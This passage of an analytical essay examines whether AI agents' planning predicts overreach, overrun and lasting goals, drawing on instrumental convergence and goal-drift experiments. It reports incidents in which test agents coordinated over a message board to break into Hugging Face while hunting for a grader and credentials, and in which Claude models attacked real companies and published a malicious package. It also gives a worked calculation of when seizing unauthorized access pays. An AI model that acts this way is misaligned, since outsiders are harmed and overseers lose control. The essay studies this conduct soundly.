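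Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training tasks by regret, the difference between the best possible score and the agent's score. An agent that collects useless keys has high regret in mazes with few chests, so it is trained on more of those mazes. In theory, this method prevents the problem if training is perfect. It helped in most of their experiments, but one version did worse than ordinary training on the keys-and-chests task. That version estimated the best possible score from the agent's own past results, which were rarely good enough in those mazes to show how much higher it could score.

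For a coding agent, the equivalent tasks would be bugs that don't need a new test, such as those an existing test already covers. The reward would also have to penalize wasted steps, as Tao and colleagues' reward did, but this penalty can also discourage a long test that the task needs.

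## Whether setting subgoals predicts goal pursuit beyond the task

An unnecessary test mostly wastes computation, but an agent that sets itself subgoals might cause more harm. While repairing the export, the invoice agent could find a colleague's password in a settings file and use it to look inside the live customer database. It could keep editing the code after the user says the company no longer wants the export. Or, on an unrelated job weeks later, it could try to keep its access to the billing server because such access is generally useful.

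These are three ways of going beyond a task. *Overreach* is using means the user did not authorize. *Overrun* is continuing after the task is finished or withdrawn. A *lasting goal* is one the agent still pursues after the episode ends. An episode is a single run from the user's request to the closing message. An agent can show one of these without the others. For example, the agent that borrows the password may stop as soon as the export works, and the agent that keeps editing abandoned code may never open a file it shouldn't.

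Planning and testing could therefore predict one kind of goal pursuit beyond the task but not others, or even make one kind more likely and another less likely. An agent whose steps are subgoals should drop them when the user withdraws the task, but the same flexibility might lead it to find a password that an agent with a fixed routine would never have looked for.

### Why different goals lead to the same subgoals

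Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents with very different goals would have reason to seek many of the same things, such as money, computing power and their own continued operation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed the point and called it instrumental convergence. Resources help with almost any goal, and an agent can't pursue its goal once someone switches it off, so an agent can behave this way without any special liking for power.

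A small-scale version applies to the invoice agent. Suppose that a correct repair is worth 1, that access to the live database would raise the chance of one from 80% to 82%, and that getting access takes time worth 0.01. The net gain is 0.01, so the agent should get access unless it gives more weight than that to staying within what the user allowed. If the repair is instead impossible without the database and has a 20% chance of success with it, the net gain is 0.19, and the weight needed to hold the agent back is 19 times as large.

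So agents should overreach most often where the permitted route is blocked. An outcome reward will also encourage forbidden means if it can't detect them, just as it encourages agents to write tests if it doesn't count the time the tests take.

The more alarming version of the argument also assumes that the agent has a lasting goal, which makes resources far more attractive. An agent that cares only about one repair has no use for spare servers once the export works. But if it also cares about 100 later repairs, and access to the servers raises each one's chance of success by two percentage points, that access is worth two successful repairs on average, twice the value of the current one. Instrumental convergence doesn't give a reason to think that the agent has such a goal.

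An agent without lasting goals could still behave consistently enough to cause trouble. If it works out anew in every session that more access would help, it will seek access each time. But it won't put effort into keeping that access for later unless doing so helps with the current task.

### Long tasks and wanting

Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argues that competence at long tasks and goal pursuit are nearly the same property. Long real-world tasks bring obstacles that no plan foresees, and an agent will rarely finish such a task unless it keeps returning to its target after each obstacle. Soares calls this "wanting" in a behaviorist sense, without making claims about the agent's inner states. A chess program wants checkmate in this sense because it keeps working toward it however its opponent moves.

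The invoice agent wants a working export in the same sense. When its first fix added a blank row, it changed the fix instead of giving up or doing something else. This part of the argument fits coding agents well. It also fits the training results, since reinforcement learning made Du and colleagues' agent more persistent as well as more successful.

Soares also claims, with what he admits is less argument, that the target an agent ends up pursuing need not be the one its developers trained it on or asked for. Humans evolved to want good meals and warm nights because these went along with having descendants, but later invented birth control. An agent might likewise learn to want things that merely accompanied success in training. If its developers later tried to shut it down, they would be another obstacle to getting those things.

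"Target" means something different in each of these two claims. In a single run, the agent's target comes from the prompt and changes when the prompt does. An agent could pursue every assignment stubbornly, perhaps enough to overreach, without having any goal that lasts from one run to the next. The maze agent that collected useless keys shows that training can turn a subgoal into a goal in its own right. But competence at long tasks isn't evidence that this has happened, because an agent that had learned exactly the right goal would be just as competent.

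A critical review that accompanies Soares' post lists three ways to avoid the problem, at least in principle. An agent may also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to outweigh the task. Its persistence may not extend to turning against its operators in unfamiliar situations. Or people may choose not to build agents that pursue long tasks on their own. The third option is no longer available for coding, because companies already sell such agents. The first is the scruple in the database example, which developers can try to train.

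### Limits that come with a subgoal

The same facts about subgoals also support a more hopeful argument, that someone who pursues a step only for the sake of a larger plan has a reason not to wreck the rest of it. If the invoice agent's step "reproduce the missing rows" is a means to repairing the export, the agent shouldn't delete the customer records to complete that step, because later steps need them.

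Ritchie and colleagues give an office example of an agent that loses sight of the larger requirement. The agent closes a budget gap by canceling a cheap, little-used software subscription, which breaks a connection that another tool depends on. An agent that kept the larger requirement in view would have checked whether anything depended on the subscription before canceling it.

The argument also extends to several agents or people working toward the same end, and on this view instrumental convergence could make agents considerate. An agent that understands its task as part of a shared project should leave tools in working order, tell others what it has done, and avoid using up what they will need. Money and server access are useful to everyone in the project, so the agent has a reason to keep them available rather than seize them.

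But these limits protect only what the larger plan includes. A cook who cares about the restaurant has a reason not to waste the other cooks' ingredients, but caring about the restaurant gives him no reason to avoid harming a stranger across town. Similarly, if an agent's only goal is to pass a test, the argument gives it no reason to avoid harming the owner of a server that happens to be in the way. If it treats the request as part of what its user wants more generally, it has many reasons for restraint. So we should expect some agents to take care with each other's tools but not with anyone else's.

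Another reason to doubt that planning predicts overreach is that many plans may be habits. An agent that writes a to-do list because bug reports usually come with one has no aim beyond the list, so the list is little evidence of what the agent would do with a password it found. But habits can easily lead to overreach too. An agent may have learned many ways of getting into computers, along with the habit of trying things until something works. It may then use forbidden methods simply because it goes through them all.

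### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in about 1,300 transcripts.

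The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a program through a specified weakness and retrieve secret text, called a flag, as proof. An estimated 30–40% of the programs can't be attacked that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave each other messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

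Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without attacking anything. But they had also read the benchmark's paper, and believed that a grader would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way. So they tried to find out how the grader worked, partly by searching Hugging Face. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such check, and the agents could have had a perfect score by submitting the flags. A false belief about what the task required kept the project going, as it did with the search for the Tea in Pokémon, but this time the project harmed outsiders.

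An AI model sorted 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour by their apparent reasons for joining. An agent could have several reasons, and the researchers had no time to check the sorting in detail.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials in general | 66 |
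| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents overreached on a large scale, mostly in service of the task. They often wrote that the attack went beyond what they had been asked to do. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. These objections rarely changed much. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

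The 66 agents with a general interest in infrastructure and credentials fit the convergence argument best. They could have wanted these things for their own sake, but one agent's behavior suggests they wanted them as means to other goals. That agent had coordinated much of the earlier cheating, and it hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the program it had to attack. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the break-in, which an agent that valued access for its own sake would have had no reason to do.

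It is harder to say whether the agents would have kept working after they succeeded, because nobody could observe that. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra says that they kept coordinating after they found the answers, and turned to understanding and manipulating the scoring system. But from the agents' point of view, the answers weren't enough to pass, so the task wasn't finished. Many runs also ended at the same moment on July 12, probably because something outside stopped them.

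### Helping after the run is over

The best candidate for a lasting goal in the Hugging Face incident is the agents' willingness to help each other. Several ran experiments that could ruin their own attempts and would give the others information only after their own runs had ended. One wrote that it would not see the result after it exited, but that sending it would be altruistic. Another let the others persuade it to end its run early, even though it had a very large budget left.

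The sacrifice was often smaller than it looks, because many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing a flag. The agent with the large budget reasoned that its utility might be "already near zero". Another agent, with better prospects, had proposed one of these experiments and was about to run it, but deleted it minutes before submitting its work. It judged that the existing evidence was more than 90% certain and that the experiment might make its own task fail. This reasoning is close to the earlier formula for when a test is worth writing, and it led the agent to give up a test that would have helped the group.

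Habit could also explain some of the helping. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, and agents may have mistaken requests on the board for instructions. Agents not trained to cooperate might have ignored the board or used it only to take what they needed.

The agents were also careful with each other's work, as the argument about shared projects predicts. They agreed on signals for holding off and for vetoing a change, and one agent waited out an announced countdown before replacing another agent's file. Meanwhile, they were breaking into a company that had no part in their project. Considerate behavior inside a group is therefore poor evidence of how agents will treat people outside it.

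### Claude in other people's systems

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models entered real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional company. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did because of a setup error. The prompts also didn't list which systems were in bounds.

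Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It planned to get into its target by publishing a malicious package in the public repository from which Python programmers download software. It needed an account to publish the package, an email address to open the account and, it thought, a phone number to get the email address. So it looked for money to pay for a phone number, trying payment credentials and searching for cryptocurrency. The exercise was about finding a piece of text, but the chain of subgoals led the model to search for money, much as one would expect from the convergence argument.

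The search for money was also brief. When it failed, the model found a free email service and went back to the package. It treated money as a means and replaced it with a free alternative, as an agent should with a subgoal. But this didn't protect the 15 outside systems that installed the package, or the security company whose database the model then entered.

Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning about whether the systems were real. It found no coordination between agents in the four incidents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. On this account, the agents overreached without having lasting goals. However, Anthropic was examining its own models, and METR has since agreed to investigate independently. Seven runs are too few to rule out a goal that would appear only in other circumstances.

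The incident with Claude Opus 4.7 shows how much a model's behavior can depend on being told what is permitted. After about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success, the model found a real company with almost the same name and attacked it. Anthropic reran the model from points in this transcript, sometimes with small changes to the text. The model acted against the company's site in about 69% of unmodified reruns and about 67% of reruns with an added record showing that the business was real. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, and what remained was mostly harmless reading. A firmer note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

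So the model did respond to a limit on its means, but it rarely looked for one unprompted. It raised the question of ownership or permission in only 1.5% of the reruns.

Mythos 5 was also more likely to obey a limit it had just read. Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when this message was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one turn since, and in 40% when it had taken three. Without the message, it never stopped. The message was still in the context window after three turns, so forgetting it doesn't explain the decline. Anthropic suspects a momentum effect, in which the model continues a course of action because it is already following it.

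This momentum looks more like habit than planning, because the value of the flag and the rule about scope were the same after one turn and after three, and only the amount of recent activity differed. But a planner might have worked out an exception to the rule in those turns, so the result doesn't completely exclude planning.

In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and recognized that the task was now impossible. It tried to quit, as it should have, but the command failed because of a fault in the harness. It tried to quit seven more times, and between attempts it broke into third parties' systems. Someone who read only the later actions would wrongly think the agent had refused to give up.

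In three of the incidents, the model turned to outsiders after the permitted route had failed or made no progress, and the Hugging Face agents mostly had impossible tasks. This fits the prediction that overreach is most common where the permitted route is blocked. Mythos 5 is the exception, since it reached the internet within about 30 actions and chose its plan soon afterward.

### Giving up a temporary goal

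Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested overrun more directly with a simulated investment fund. They gave an agent a main goal, such as keeping the carbon emissions of its investments low, and told it to pursue profit first, as a temporary step. The agent was supposed to notice when the fund reached a certain size and return to the main goal. The researchers were looking for early signs of what they call intrinsification, in which an agent permanently adopts an instrumental goal.

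The experiment measured two kinds of drift. The first is the drop in the share of its available money that the agent puts into the right stocks, relative to a baseline run where it had only the main goal. If it invests 80% correctly in the baseline and 60% after the temporary goal, it scores 0.2. The second is the agent's failure to sell stocks left over from the temporary goal. If these make up 40% of its final portfolio, compared with 5% in the baseline, it scores 0.35.

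All four models drifted more after a longer temporary phase. They also drifted without any temporary goal when under pressure from news stories and emails to change course. With profit as the main goal, plainly stated in the prompt, scores for purchases ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and with low emissions as the main goal, from 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the agent to pursue only its assigned goal reduced drift significantly in every case. Arike and colleagues found that drift accompanied a growing tendency to continue patterns in the text as the context filled up, which again suggests that habit contributes to it.

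Those models date from 2024. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with newer ones, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the same kind of pressure, the newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. But several of them drifted too when they took over a run in which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across these tests.

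In the version with a temporary goal, Menon and colleagues told the agents to keep emissions low at first and then to pursue profit. Most models that took over from GPT-4o-mini correctly identified profit as the current goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but they failed to sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited.

These agents bought for the new goal but left their old holdings alone, so their overrun is better described as neglect than as attachment to the old goal. An agent that had come to value low emissions for their own sake would presumably have put its new money into low-emission investments too. The history the agents inherited contained few examples of selling, and they may have continued that pattern.

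The drift score exaggerates the difference between short and long temporary phases when an agent doesn't sell. For a fully invested fund, the score is the share held in the wrong stocks. Suppose each step brings the same budget, prices stay the same, and GPT-4o-mini keeps buying low-emission stocks for the ten steps between the end of the phase and the handover. After a 16-step phase, a new agent that buys correctly for ten steps and never sells ends with a score of 26/36, or 0.72. After a 32-step phase, the same behavior gives 42/52, or 0.81. Menon and colleagues found more drift after the longer phase, but some of the increase could come from this arithmetic rather than from the longer phase influencing the agent more. Arike and colleagues' separate score for purchases doesn't have this problem.

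Another of Menon and colleagues' experiments comes closer to the devaluation test. The agent pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote its standing instructions to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons at length before acting usually switched. No message pointed out the change, so the models that continued may not have noticed it. Their persistence would then be a failure of attention, but still a problem for a user who had changed the instructions.

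### Whether the planning made a difference

The agents in these incidents planned a great deal. They divided up work, kept notes, tested their tools and assigned tasks. But we can't tell from these incidents whether agents that plan or test more are more likely to overreach, because that would require a comparison with runs in which nothing went wrong. Wijk and colleagues selected most of their transcripts because the agents had used the message board, and Anthropic's seven runs all ended in a break-in.

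Writing tests is unlikely to be strongly connected to breaking into systems, because a behavior that appears in most runs can't do much to pick out the few that go badly wrong. Most of the models that Chen and colleagues studied wrote test files on most tasks. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic thought Claude might have reached the internet, and found six runs with a break-in. Most of the other runs probably offered no opportunity for one, so these figures don't give the rate at which Claude breaks into systems.

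An agent's situation was a much better predictor than whether it set subgoals. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the Hugging Face attack joined in. Their tasks and remaining budgets differed, but nearly all had encountered the same invitation. About 95% of the agents in the attack also came from a single research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, so the model may have mattered as much as the message board.

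A comparison by Anthropic suggests that developers can reduce overreach without making a model worse at long tasks. Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%, even though Mythos 5.1 was the most capable model in the comparison. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was simulated, so they could behave differently on real systems.

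The closest thing to a test of whether planning affects overrun is a comparison of models with and without extended reasoning. In Menon and colleagues' handover experiment under pressure, the reasoning versions resisted inherited drift better, and the reasoning version of Sonnet also did better when the goal changed. It had no advantage in the experiment with a temporary goal. Reasoning isn't the same as writing a plan, but these results give some support to the idea that agents overrun less when they think about their goals.

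Training could spread a tendency to overreach just as it spreads useful habits. Ritchie and colleagues' training on office tasks carried over to software tasks, and a readiness to get around obstacles might carry over too. The transferred behaviors they describe all concern staying on track within a task. Their transfer should make agents less likely to go beyond the task, but it doesn't show what agents will do when the permitted route is blocked.

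Written plans and notes can also keep an unsanctioned project going even if no agent has a lasting goal. The agent that started the Hugging Face message board was running low on budget when another agent arrived with the same task and far more budget. The first agent sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The second agent noted that it didn't need to repeat a check the first had already made, and went on to direct hundreds of other agents. Agents also backed up notes on the board in case their own machines reset. Anthropic's progress files similarly let agents continue work on a website that takes many sessions to build.

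A later group of agents found the board after most of the first group had gone, and adopted some of its methods. No single agent needed a goal that outlasted its own run. Deleting the files would probably have done more to end the project than changing any one agent's goals, and a developer who looks for lasting goals only inside the model would miss this.

Tests can also lead an agent to stop, if it tests the right thing. The internal research model in one of Anthropic's incidents spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real. It misread the results at first and attacked outside systems, but stopped after recognizing that a target was a real company. Mythos 5, which never checked systematically, did not stop. Two runs are weak evidence, and the research model's stop was probably luck, since it backed off in only about 5.5% of reruns from the same point. But agents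 that routinely test whether their patch works could also test whether they have permission, and Opus 4.7's response to a plain notice suggests that the answer would sometimes change what they do.
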